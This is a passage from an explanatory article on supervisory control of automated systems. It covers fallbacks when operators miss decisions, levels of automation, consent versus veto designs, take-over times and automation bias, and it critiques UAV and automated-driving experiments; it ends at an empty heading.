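# Human performance when supervisory control falls back to automated functions

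## How a system acts when its operator does not answer

In supervisory control, a computer controls a machine continuously while a person sets goals, watches the machine work and intervenes from time to time. Aircraft, ships, power stations, chemical plants and industrial robots all work this way to some degree. The name comes from an analogy with managing staff. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* that a supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In the strict sense, the computer senses the effects of its own actions and corrects them, with only blanket authorisation from the person. The person plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result.

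Some supervised systems need a decision from the operator at certain moments. The operator may be busy, slow or out of contact, so the designer has to choose in advance what the system does if no decision comes. A missed input is an expected operator response that does not arrive before the deadline. A fallback is the system's switch to an automated function because of a missed input.

### The five steps of a fallback

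In *Varying Levels of Automation on UAS Operator Responses to Traffic Resolution Advisories*, Kenny and Fern had licensed pilots control a simulated unmanned aircraft in the crowded airspace around Los Angeles. The simulation included TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that airliners carry. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. In one of the study's four control modes, the software prepared the matching altitude change, and the pilot only had to click Accept or Reject. If the pilot clicked neither within five seconds, the software changed the altitude.

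The fallback starts with a request to the operator, such as an alert with sound and text. The designer decides what counts as an answer, and it need not be a click. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) describes a ground collision avoidance system for combat aircraft that warns the pilot to pull up. The pilot answers by pulling up hard. If the pilot does nothing, the computer takes control and flies the recovery.

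The response window is the time between the request and the moment the system acts without an answer. The physical situation usually determines its length. The simulated aircraft flew at 90 knots, so it covered about 230 metres in its five-second window. Other warnings leave more time. In *Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, Bleakley and Sunil simulated large unmanned aircraft with a traffic display that warns the pilot up to 75 seconds before a predicted loss of safe separation. After an engine failure on the take-off run, according to Inagaki, pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the failure, decide whether to abort and begin to brake. Communication delay can also shorten the window. Kenny and Fern put the delay on a satellite link at up to two seconds, so if the aircraft itself counts the five seconds, the operator may have only three.

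When the window closes, the system carries out its default action. In the example it climbs.

The operator then needs to know what happened. The National Academies discuss a collision avoidance system that the US Navy planned to install on its Triton aircraft. They accept that, because of closing speeds and link delays, the system must manoeuvre the aircraft automatically from on board. They add that the operator must learn of the manoeuvre, including any departure from the planned flight path, as soon as possible afterwards. Otherwise, the operator might send the aircraft back to its old altitude and into the traffic.

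The last step is to give the operator a chance to override, which is harder to provide than to promise. Olson and Wuennenberg note in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft* that Global Hawk, a large surveillance aircraft, gives its operator only limited manual control, so the operator may have to override by entering new instructions. The operator also needs situation awareness to override well. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army primer on air defence, follow the engineer Mica Endsley in describing this as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

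### The ten levels of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, treated automation as a matter of degree, and its ten-level scale became the standard reference. The first two columns below paraphrase a simplified version that Sheridan published in 1992. The other two, which are not part of the scale, relate the levels to terms from aviation and from the debate on weapons.

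| Level | What the computer does | Management mode | Place of the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | Manual | In the loop |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Manual, with advice | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Manual, with advice | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Manual, with advice | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Consent | In the loop |
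| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Exception | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Exception, if the person can still intervene | On the loop, on the same condition |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Close to autonomous | Mostly out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own logic calls for it | Close to autonomous | Mostly out of the loop |
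| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Autonomous | Out of the loop |

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and acts only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action, usually within a set time. Olson and Wuennenberg take both terms from Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation, and apply them to collision avoidance. In their version of management by exception, the aircraft starts its manoeuvre at once and the operator can intervene afterwards, so the term covers level 7 as well as level 6. A person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can stop an action.

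The same advisory can be at different levels of automation. Inagaki puts ordinary TCAS at level 4, because it cannot move the aircraft and pilots may disregard an advisory they are sure is wrong. With Kenny and Fern's five-second box, the advisory is at level 6. Bleakley and Sunil connected it directly to the flight controls, so the aircraft followed the advisory without waiting for anyone, which is roughly level 7.

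### Approval required or time to veto

Level 5 and level 6 systems behave identically as long as the operator answers. If the operator does not respond to a proposed climb, a level 5 system does not climb, because it requires approval, while a level 6 system climbs because the operator has not refused. If an operator misses one request in ten, a level 5 system therefore leaves a tenth of its proposals undone, and a level 6 system carries out that tenth without a human decision.

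The length of the veto window matters as much as the level. As the window shrinks towards zero, level 6 becomes level 7, because the operator has no time to veto. If the window grows without limit and the screen has an Accept button, level 6 becomes level 5. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) considers whether a human controls a weapon at all when its operator has a very restricted time to veto an attack. Its answer depends on whether the operator is actually able to use the veto, which it treats as a legal and ethical question as well as a technical one.

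According to Inagaki, the human keeps final authority up to level 5, but from level 6 the design violates the principle of human-centred automation, which reserves that authority for the human. This seems formally right, but in practice an attentive operator with ample time to veto an action may exercise more judgement than one who approves every request by reflex.

There are also good reasons to choose level 6. Inagaki cites the engineer William Rouse's argument that people need help most when they are least able to manage the helper, and that someone with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task unaided. Requiring consent is also a weakness under time pressure, because the operator needs enough information and time to give meaningful approval. Inagaki also reports a computer simulation that compared levels 5, 6 and 7 in an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam generator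 tube in a nuclear plant. Level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time, while level 7 was best for the operator's mental workload. The operators were also simulated, so the results are better evidence about the structure of the task than about how real crews behave.

When an operator can veto an automated action, silence is ambiguous because the system receives no input whatever the reason for it. The operator may agree with a proposed action, such as a climb, and see no reason to respond. Silence can also come from complacency, which is insufficient checking of trusted automation, or from the related problem of automation bias, which is following an automated output, or leaving it uncorrected, without checking it against other evidence.

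### Execute, hold or move to a safer state

A system can also hold its current state until the operator answers, instead of carrying out its plan. The robot in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) moves to the next step only after the operator has validated the last one, and the operator can order a repeat or take manual control. A slow answer delays the job but does little other harm, because a half-tightened bolt normally stays where it is.

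The remaining kind of default moves the system to a safer state. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), an AI model that interprets camera images either selects one cautious manoeuvre for an autonomous ship or abstains, between an alert and a human override. The manoeuvre is meant to give the human time to respond, and the human can override it immediately.

If the unmanned aircraft's operator does not answer within five seconds, what happens next depends on the default. If the default is to execute the plan, the aircraft climbs. This is desirable if the other aircraft is really there, but TCAS occasionally produces an unnecessary advisory, in which case the aircraft leaves its assigned altitude for no reason. If the default is to hold, the aircraft flies level towards the traffic. Holding is less cautious than it sounds, because an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and the conflict keeps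 developing. A default of moving to a safer state is hard to distinguish from executing the plan in this case, since the climb is itself a protective manoeuvre.

The two come apart when the proposal serves the mission. Imagine that the same aircraft proposes to descend for a closer photograph and gets no answer:

- Under an execute default it descends, although nobody agreed to it.
- Under a hold default it stays at its altitude and loses the picture.
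- Under a safer-state default it might break off and fly to a prearranged waiting point, which gives up more of the mission but puts distance between the aircraft and whatever hazard lies below.

An execute default therefore carries out actions that a silent operator would have rejected, and a hold default blocks actions that the operator would have approved. Which mistake is worse depends on the action. The ten-level scale is not much help in choosing a default, because it grades one action at a time. Level 6 describes the execute default, and a hold default is level 5 with a deadline. A safer-state default combines two levels, since the aircraft needs approval to descend (level 5) but not to retreat (level 7).

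### Missed answers, poor performance and lost links

An operator who does not respond normally loses only that one decision. The aircraft climbs, and the next advisory opens a new window with the same two buttons.

Adaptive automation takes more away from the operator. It changes its own level during work, for example when the operator's performance drops or the workload climbs too high. Inagaki describes systems that track task performance, or bodily signs such as heart rate and pupil size, and hand a function to the automation past one threshold and back to the human past another. An adaptive version of the example could respond to a run of poor decisions by taking over collision avoidance. The operator would then get no more requests until the measurements recovered. A single missed click is weak evidence for such a step, because the operator may have been talking to air traffic control.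 A designer can still link the two mechanisms by using the count of missed inputs as the measure of performance.

An operator can also seem silent because the communication link was lost. The operator may have clicked Reject after two seconds, but the aircraft never received it. A system that executes by default would then overrule the operator's decision. This silence is not evidence of the operator's attention or skill, so it makes no sense to treat it as a lapse or as consent.

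According to Bleakley and Sunil, an aircraft that loses its link to the operator follows a set procedure. It changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert controllers that the link is down, then flies to a predefined waypoint. It circles there to give the link time to return, and after a set delay it may begin an approach to land. Automatic collision avoidance keeps working throughout because it doesn't need the link. Controllers in the simulations preferred the aircraft to return automatically to its approved lost-link altitude once it was clear of a conflict, which would limit secondary conflicts and their own workload. A lost link is more serious for weapons, and US policy on autonomous weapons addresses it separately.

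### The same words in other fields

Terminology varies across fields. EU Drone Port outlines a scale from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities that drafts rules for drones. At level 4, called "manage by exception", the machine works independently and alerts the human only when a problem arises, so the human has no routine veto.

"Fallback" is the more misleading word, because it often refers to the human. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined the classic arrangement in which automatic equipment runs a process and a person has to take over when conditions become abnormal. Driving standards kept this arrangement. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes the classification of self-driving levels that RoboticLab's *Definitions, Classification, and Levels of Autonomy* describes as the official one in the United States. At Level 3, the person in the driver's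 seat is the "fallback-ready user", who must resume driving when the car issues a take-over request. If the driver does not respond, some cars perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, a move to a safer state that usually ends in a stop. In supervisory control, "fallback" refers to that stop, which is triggered by the driver's failure to respond.

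## Why operators miss the request

Before answering a request, an operator has to notice the alert, work out what it is about, choose a response and move a hand or foot. The time for each step varies from one occasion to the next, so even a competent operator is sometimes late. A designer who knows how response times vary can estimate how often operators will be late.

### A race between the answer and the deadline

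Let T be the length of the window, d the communication delay that uses up part of it, and F(t) the probability that the operator answers within t seconds. Then

P(miss) = 1 − F(T − d)

Karimi, Barbin and colleagues (2025) use the same quantity in *Comparative safety analysis of take-over control mechanisms of conditionally automated vehicles*. They call 1 − F(t) the survivor function and define it as the probability that a driver fails to take over within time t.

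The share of requests an operator misses can depend heavily on the time allowed, as an example with invented numbers shows. If response times follow a lognormal distribution, most are short and a few are very long. With a median of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithms of the times, the operator misses about 20% of requests when the window is 5 seconds and about 2% when it is 10 seconds. If satellite delay takes up 2 seconds of the 5-second window, the operator has only 3 seconds to respond and misses half the requests.

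The mean response time is a poor guide to how long the response window should be. In this example the mean is 3.6 seconds, and operators would miss 38% of requests if the window were that long. Reducing misses to one in a hundred would require a window of about 12 seconds, and reducing them to one in a thousand would require about 19 seconds.

The formula also needs a correction for requests that the operator never notices. If the operator notices only a fraction p of requests, the probability of a miss becomes 1 − p × F(T − d). If 5% go unnoticed, for example, the operator misses 7% of requests with the 10-second window instead of 2%, and would miss at least 5% with a window of any length. A longer window helps only when the operator has noticed the request but is slow to respond, so reducing the 5% requires a better alert.

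### How long drivers take

Most measured response times come from automated cars, whose drivers answer a take-over request by braking, steering or pressing a button. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) provides the best-known evidence on how much these times vary. According to Claims Journal (2017), 26 people aged 20 to 52 drove a simulated car at 70 mph, with and without a distracting task, and received requests at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, during which a car at that speed covers about 60 to 800 metres. Drivers were slower and varied more with the distracting task.

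These drivers faced no emergency, so the longest times probably reflect choice as much as ability. But they received a request about every half-minute and must have been expecting the next one, unlike real drivers. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) reports that the researchers advised designing for the range of times, not just the average. The invented example above leads to the same conclusion.

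*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies. Mean take-over times ranged from 0.87 seconds, when drivers had to brake for a bright red stop sign, to 19.8 seconds, when the car gave them a 60-second countdown. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. They took longer when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

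Conditions with longer mean times also had more variable times. Adding a second or two to the window may therefore not fix a slow response, because the slowest drivers fall even further behind the average. *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) notes that its meta-analysis used mean times, that individual drivers could have been much slower, and that collisions are the outliers of the distribution.

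The data also allow a rough check on the invented example. In the 14 studies that reported both, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was typically 1.123 times the median. For a lognormal distribution, that ratio implies a standard deviation of the logarithms of about 0.48, compared with the 0.6 assumed above. With the same median, the 5-second window would then miss about 14% of requests instead of 20%.

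People also adjust to the time they have. Zhang and colleagues cite Eriksson and Stanton's review of earlier experiments, in which the most common windows were 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds and the corresponding mean take-over times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds. On average, take-over time rose by about half a second for each extra second of window. These times come from different experiments with different tasks, so the window may not explain the whole increase. But if it explains much of it, F depends on T, and lengthening the window prevents fewer misses than the formula gives.

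The control that operators must use to respond also affects how long they take. Karimi and colleagues had thirty Norwegian drivers take back control of a simulated car with the pedals, a dedicated button or the steering wheel. In the last run, two crashed cars blocked the lane 5 seconds ahead, and each driver could use only one of the three controls. Drivers took 1.04 seconds on average with the pedals, 2.00 with the steering wheel and 2.49 with the button. One of the ten drivers with the button took 6.64 seconds, while the other nine averaged about 2.

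Most people would brake anyway on seeing a wreck, whereas pressing the button is an extra step that ordinary driving never requires. The Accept button on an unmanned aircraft's control screen is also an extra step, although its operator has no pedal to reach for. Four of the thirty drivers crashed, three with the button and one with the steering wheel. Only one driver missed the 5-second deadline, so at least three responded in time and still crashed, which shows that a deadline can leave enough time to respond but too little for the response to help.

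Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators. *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* (Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues, 2026) reviews a smaller body of research on real roads, where drivers responded faster than in simulators and became faster still over repeated rides. In the paper's own experiment, eight professional driving assessors sat in the back of a car behind a dummy steering wheel, watched the road on a screen and dealt with take-over requests in real Dutch traffic jams while a hidden human drove. The assessors generally kept watching the road and stayed ready to intervene, although the rules allowed them to look away while the system was active.

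This is encouraging, but it may not generalize well to ordinary commuters. The participants train driving examiners for a living, and the sessions were short. They also had to describe aloud what they saw and thought, which itself helps keep a driver's attention on the road. The experiment produced an analysis of those remarks but no take-over times.

### Several requests at once

The operator of several unmanned aircraft, unlike the driver of one car, may receive a second request while still dealing with the first. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes such an operator as the single server of a queue. People can switch quickly between problems that need thought, but they solve only one at a time, so the others wait.

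In the simplest queue of this kind, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and the operator handles them in order of arrival at an average rate μ, which must be higher than λ. If handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few long), then

P(wait plus handling > T) = exp(−(μ − λ)T)

In another invented example, the operator needs 10 seconds on average to handle a request, so μ is 6 a minute, and the window is 30 seconds. The operator misses about 22% of requests when they arrive at 3 a minute, and 47% when they arrive at 4.5 a minute. A 50% increase in requests more than doubles the proportion missed, although the operator works just as fast and is still idle for a quarter of the time. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research that operators should not spend more than 70% of their time interacting with the system. At 4.5 requests a minute, the operator in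 this example spends 75%.

The formula overstates misses when expired requests leave the queue, because it applies to an operator who finishes every request, including those past their deadline, while live ones wait. In a system with a fallback, the automation has already dealt with the expired requests. If each request vanishes from the screen at its deadline, even when the operator is halfway through it, the proportion missed becomes (1 − ρ)q / (1 − ρq), where q is the result of the first formula and ρ is λ/μ, the ratio used there. This gives about 13% at 3 requests a minute and 18% at 4.5. Clearing expired requests off the screen therefore substantially reduces misses for a busy operator. Some of that benefit is lost if the operator then has to check what the automation did, because checking adds work to the queue.

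Queueing turned out to be a small part of the problem when Mitchell and colleagues measured it. Twelve people each supervised four simulated aircraft that had to strike a list of targets at set times. Each person worked through two 30-minute sessions, one with few changes of plan and one with many. The researchers recorded how long aircraft waited for attention and sorted the waiting by cause:

| Cause of waiting | Few changes of plan | Many changes of plan |
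|---|---|---|
| The operator had not realised that an aircraft needed attention | 63% | 72% |
| The operator was busy with another aircraft | 5% | 11% |
| The operator was working on the aircraft's problem | 32% | 17% |

The share of waiting caused by queueing more than doubled in the busier session, as the theory predicts. But most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, so p in the earlier formula was a bigger problem than F. Typically, an aircraft circled over a target, ready to fire, because the operator had forgotten it, or flew into a threat area without the operator noticing.

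The 63% and 72% figures for lost awareness are probably somewhat too high. The researchers counted a wait as queueing only if the operator turned to the aircraft promptly after finishing with another one. They counted any other wait during which the operator was not working on the aircraft as lost awareness, including waits that were hard to classify. Waiting from lost awareness also had a very strong negative correlation with the performance score (−0.89, against −0.59 for queueing). Part of this correlation results from how the two were measured, since a missed target both lowered the score and added 30 seconds of waiting. Still, the gap between the causes is so wide that a stricter classification would be unlikely to reverse it.

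More help from the software did not reliably reduce waiting. Participants worked with four levels of support. Aircraft waited least when the software acted unless the operator vetoed it, though this may also have led to more wrong shots. The longest waits in the busy session came at the next level down, where the software displayed a timeline of each aircraft's schedule, predicted periods of overload and suggested ways to relieve them. Operators who could see future conflicts tried to fix the whole schedule. They kept asking headquarters to postpone a strike until the last possible moment, while other aircraft waited. With only three people at each level, this is weak evidence for ranking designs, but a helpful display could plausibly make things worse in this way.

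Waiting also limits how many vehicles one person can supervise. A standard estimate from robotics is the time a vehicle can safely run alone divided by the time the operator needs to attend to it, plus one. If a vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and needs 20 seconds of attention (again invented figures), one person can manage four. Mitchell and colleagues count any wait before the operator starts on the problem as part of the attention time. With a 20-second wait, the estimate falls to 60/40 + 1, or 2.5 vehicles.

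This helps explain why published estimates of capacity differ so much. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reports that experimental operators could control up to twelve Tomahawk missiles when they managed only the missions and the missiles did everything else. The estimate for unmanned combat aircraft attacking air defences was five.

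### Attention over a long watch

Operators also become worse at noticing things the longer they watch. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have known about it since experiments on radar operators in the 1940s. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2018) tested whether it affects people who supervise an automated car. Participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes, and their only task was to look out for hazards. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). They also rated the task as demanding and stressful.

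A follow-up experiment with 60 drivers tested two explanations for this. One is that monitoring is so dull that people disengage, and the other is that it is so demanding that they run out of mental resources. Giving operators more to do should help if they are bored and hurt if they are exhausted. Drivers passed a stream of cars stopped at junctions and had to press a button when one stuck out into their lane. They detected fewer of the dangerous cars when cars appeared every two seconds than when they appeared every four. They also did worse when they could not predict which side of the road the next car would be on. Both results favour exhaustion over boredom. Accuracy fell by 7% to 21% during the drive, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second, according to Electronics360's *Operators fail to find, correct automated vehicle mistakes* (2019).

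The decline is probably not the same size in real supervision. Each stopped car was visible in the fog for about a third of a second, and 15 or 30 appeared every minute. Few real operators face events so brief and frequent, and an operator who sees one event an hour may well be bored rather than exhausted.

A more important difference for missed requests is that the drivers had to find the hazards without an alarm, whereas a request normally comes with a sound or a flashing box. A person whose attention has drifted will usually still hear a loud alarm. The vigilance decrement therefore most directly affects a person on the loop, who is supposed to notice problems unprompted. When there is an alarm, the decrement should matter mainly afterwards, because an operator who has stopped following events needs longer to work out what the request is about.

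### A warning before the request

One remedy is to have operators start part of the response before the take-over request. Lu, Zhang and colleagues tested an early request to monitor the road in *Beyond mere take-over requests* (2019). They recruited 41 drivers and analysed results from 38. The participants played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself through a town with five zebra crossings. At two of the crossings, pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle. In one session, the car issued a take-over request 5 seconds before it would have hit the pedestrians. In another, 12 seconds before every crossing, it also asked the driver to monitor the road, then issued a take-over request only if there were pedestrians.

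With the early request, drivers already had their eyes on the road when the take-over request arrived in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without it. They took just under two seconds to look up after whichever request came first, so the early one usually gave them enough time. They also braked after 1.86 seconds instead of 2.30, and under hard braking, those 0.44 seconds take another 13 km/h off the car's speed. The extra requests did little harm, since drivers braked unnecessarily only once in 114 crossings without pedestrians. Drivers also reported a lower workload and more trust in the system with the early request.

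The last session tested that trust. Lu and colleagues had told all the drivers beforehand that a take-over request would come only if the system detected the danger. The drivers received a request to monitor the road as before, but no take-over request followed when the pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians, although they had their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the take-over request. The others braked after 2.37 seconds on average, compared with 1.82 seconds the last time they had received a take-over request in the same situation, even though they now had more practice.

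The early warning made drivers quicker to answer the request, but it also taught some of them to wait for it. They had learned to respond to the beep because every earlier pedestrian had come with one. This is an acceptable trade-off if the system detects nearly everything, but less so if the person is there mainly to catch what the system misses, as in many kinds of supervisory control. Drivers might stay more alert if some hazards came without a take-over request, but the experiment did not test this.

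### Answers given without attention

So far a request has counted as missed only if no answer came in time. But an operator can also answer in time without thinking about the question, and the formulas count this as a very quick success.

Many locomotives have a vigilance device, which shows a light or sounds a buzzer at intervals and applies the brakes if the driver does not press a pedal or button within a few seconds. This fallback works well if the driver has collapsed or left the cab. It is much worse at detecting a driver who is not paying attention to the line, because the correct response is always the same. After thousands of repetitions, pressing the pedal can become a habit that needs no thought about signals or speed. Shortening the interval between requests would catch a collapsed driver sooner, but it would also give the driver more practice at responding out of habit.

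Operators can also approve requests with real content automatically if the right answer is nearly always yes. Cummings and colleagues describe an experiment by another team in which operators supervised four, six or eight unmanned combat aircraft under management by consent and could submit alternatives to the software's plan. The operators drifted into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and under the higher levels of automation the aircraft destroyed more objects that were not valid targets. This is automation bias, and it occurred even though the operators had to approve every strike.

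An operator who approves nearly every proposal may still be reading them. Suppose that 98 of every 100 proposals are sound. An attentive operator who rejects the two bad ones approves 98%, and an operator who clicks Accept without reading approves 100%. Their logs look almost the same, and neither misses a deadline. To tell them apart, a designer could insert proposals known to be bad and count how many the operator rejects, or look for answers that arrive faster than anyone could read the request.

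Drivers of automated cars can also respond to a take-over request before their attention has returned to the road. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite an on-road study in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds after a take-over to watch the road ahead as much as in normal manual driving. That is three times the 5-second window in several of the experiments above. A driver who puts both hands on the wheel after two seconds has met the deadline, and the car's software will record a successful take-over, but the driver may not be fully aware of the traffic for some time afterwards.

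## Experiments in which silence counts as consent

Under management by exception, a missed request has the same effect as an approval. Experiments on this arrangement have been small, and their results conflict on whether it works better than requiring consent. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the automation controlled and how the researchers scored its mistakes.

### A collision alert with a five-second limit

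The pilots in Kenny and Fern's simulation had 250 to 5,300 hours of flying experience, but none had operated an unmanned aircraft. Each flew four 45-minute surveillance missions, one in each control mode. They had to keep close to an assigned route, talk to air traffic control and follow any advisory to climb or descend.

The modes differed in how an advisory was put into effect. In the manual mode, the pilot clicked on the next waypoint, typed a new altitude and confirmed it. In the Knobs mode, the pilot instead used a quick-entry panel meant to resemble turning a cockpit dial. The management-by-exception mode had the Accept and Reject buttons and the automatic altitude change after five seconds. In the fully automated mode, the aircraft followed the advisory at once and the screen showed the change, so there was no pilot response to measure.

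| Mode | Mean response time | Advisories answered | Advisories complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 10.75 s | 86% | 74% |
| Knobs | 12.20 s | 74% | 64% |
| Management by exception | 3.45 s | 96% | 90% |

The differences in response time and compliance were statistically significant, but the difference in the share of advisories answered was not. Pilots who failed to comply had sometimes judged that no collision would occur, turned instead of changing altitude, or entered the wrong altitude by accident.

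The five-second limit exaggerates the gap in response times. No click could arrive after five seconds, so the management-by-exception average left out slow responses that the manual and Knobs averages included. Still, one click is clearly quicker than editing a waypoint, and the manual and Knobs averages were more than twice the five seconds pilots have to respond to TCAS II.

The 90% compliance rate is harder to interpret because it may include altitude changes that no pilot approved. Kenny and Fern define the rate as the share of advisories with which operators correctly complied, but they say the high rates may partly reflect pilots who took longer than five seconds to decide and so left the automation to comply. Pilots left about 4% of advisories unanswered in this mode. If the 90% includes those, pilots accepted about 86% and rejected about 10%. If it does not, pilots accepted 90% and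 rejected about 6%, and the aircraft followed about 94%.

On either reading, most of the improvement came from pilots clicking Accept, which they could also have done under management by consent. The experiment had no mode that offered the same two buttons but left the altitude unchanged at the deadline, so it mainly shows that accepting a prepared answer is faster than editing manually. The automatic default seems to have taken effect for only about one advisory in 25, but that is valuable if the aircraft would otherwise have flown on towards another.

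The default would matter much more over a satellite link, which could leave the pilot only three of the five seconds to respond. That is less than the average response time in the experiment, so unless pilots responded faster, the automation might decide at least half of the cases.

Some of the paper's statistics contain errors. In this kind of analysis, where n participants each try k modes, the second of the two degrees of freedom reported with each result should be (k − 1)(n − 1). The paper gives 12 for comparisons of three modes and 18 for comparisons of four, which both imply seven participants. But according to the text there were six, which would give 10 and 15.

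The figures for pre-emptive responses, in which a pilot began to change the route before the advisory came, also look misprinted. The paper gives 6.21% for the manual mode, 42.09% for Knobs and 6.20% for management by exception, but reports that the manual rate was significantly higher than the management-by-exception rate. Those two figures also have the same standard error, so the manual one is probably a copying mistake. The Knobs figure is more plausible, because pilots complained that editing took too long and said they started early to compensate.

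Kenny and Fern conclude that the operator should stay on the loop, partly because workload was lower under management by exception than under full automation. The pilots' ratings do not support the workload claim. On a ten-point scale, pilots rated physical demand almost the same under management by exception (2.21) and full automation (2.29), and they rated time pressure slightly higher under management by exception (4.43 against 3.93). A better reason to keep the operator would be that pilots reject unnecessary advisories, but the paper does not report whether the advisories they rejected were unnecessary.

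### A veto over four armed aircraft

An unwanted climb is usually a minor mistake, unlike an unwanted missile strike. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell let software fire weapons unless the operator objected. Each operator controlled four aircraft in this experiment, which Mitchell and colleagues also used to study waiting times.

Each participant worked with one of four levels of automation, with three people at each level. At the manual level, a table listed the schedule and the operator armed and fired every weapon. The passive level replaced the table with a coloured timeline. The active level added warnings of busy periods and suggestions for postponing strikes. At the highest level, super-active, the software armed and fired the weapons itself once an aircraft was at its planned target within the scheduled time. Up to 30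 seconds before each arming and each firing, a box with a countdown appeared beside the timeline, and the operator could use it to veto the action.

Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target during the mission. A red chat message appeared with a sound, and the operator had to make sure that no aircraft attacked the target. Automatic firing continued unless the operator stopped it, so a participant at the super-active level who missed the message would destroy the cancelled target by doing nothing. The busy session nominally had three cancellations and the quiet one had two, but the number of real opportunities for a mistake depended on where the operator had sent the aircraft.

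In the busy session, participants at the super-active level scored significantly higher than those at the active level, but their scores did not differ significantly from those at the manual and passive levels. In the quiet session, no level differed significantly from the others. Across both sessions, the effect of automation fell just short of significance (p = 0.076).

These scores depend on how heavily the researchers penalised wrong strikes. Participants lost 45 points for destroying a cancelled target, the same number they earned for destroying an average valid one, so a wrong strike hurt the score about as much as missing a target. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the real harm of a wrong strike is probably much greater. A heavier penalty would have favoured the passive and active levels, whose participants destroyed the fewest wrong targets.

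Participants at the super-active level also seemed to understand the current situation best, though they were no better than the others at anticipating what came next. Cummings and Mitchell say they measured this with questions in the chat window. But according to the earlier report by Mitchell and colleagues, the answers conflicted with observers' ratings, so the researchers used the ratings instead. Both accounts give the same p-values, so Cummings and Mitchell probably describe the wrong measure.

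The ratings depended partly on the automation. Observers rated awareness of the present by counting flights into threat areas where the operator failed to limit the damage, and by measuring how long aircraft waited at targets because the operator had lost track of them. Aircraft that fire automatically rarely wait for that reason, so participants at the super-active level would have received better ratings even if they understood no more than the other participants.

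Automatic firing also freed less attention than one might expect. Participants at the super-active level took about as long to answer routine chat questions as those at the manual level, and longer than those at the other two levels. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people have to make an effort to keep up with actions they do not carry out themselves.

### Was it automation bias?

Participants destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session, a significant difference. It remains large after allowing for the number of cancellations, with nominally seven mistakes in 36 opportunities against one in 24.

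Cummings and Mitchell also note that participants at the super-active level destroyed more wrong targets than those at the passive and active levels, despite higher awareness ratings. They infer that these participants had become complacent and left the firing to the computer without checking it against the updated orders, and they suggest automation bias as the reason.

The data give this inference little support. Mitchell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.878 for the difference between levels. If automation had no effect on wrong strikes, chance would produce differences at least this large in about 88% of such experiments. And the participants who destroyed the most wrong targets were at the manual level, where the computer never fired. Mitchell and colleagues attribute those mistakes to high workload, a scanning routine that had become automatic, and the short time between a cancellation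 and the planned strike. The same causes could explain the mistakes at the super-active level.

The numbers are also tiny. Three participants with five cancellations each would have had 15 chances to stop an attack at the super-active level. They correctly cancelled 13, so if the nominal count is right, at most about two wrong strikes went ahead, and one inattentive participant could have accounted for both.

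The way participants cancelled the attacks suggests that they were not complacent. They used the veto box in only five of the 13 cases. In the other eight, they deleted the target from the aircraft's plan, which took more steps, and Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that participants understood the problem well. Timing may also explain it, because the veto box did not appear until 30 seconds before the action, so anyone who read the message earlier could not yet use it.

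None of this rules out automation bias. With three people at each level, only a very large effect would have been statistically significant. The count of wrong strikes could also include both operators who never read the cancellation and operators who read it but assumed the software would handle it. Only the second group relied too much on the automation, and the experiment would have needed to record who read which message to tell the two groups apart.

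Cummings and Mitchell conclude that management by exception may be unsuitable for releasing weapons but suitable for reconnaissance and other tasks in which mistakes do less harm. This advice seems right, although the harm a wrong strike can do supports it better than the difference they observed between levels.

### Why comparisons of consent and exception disagree

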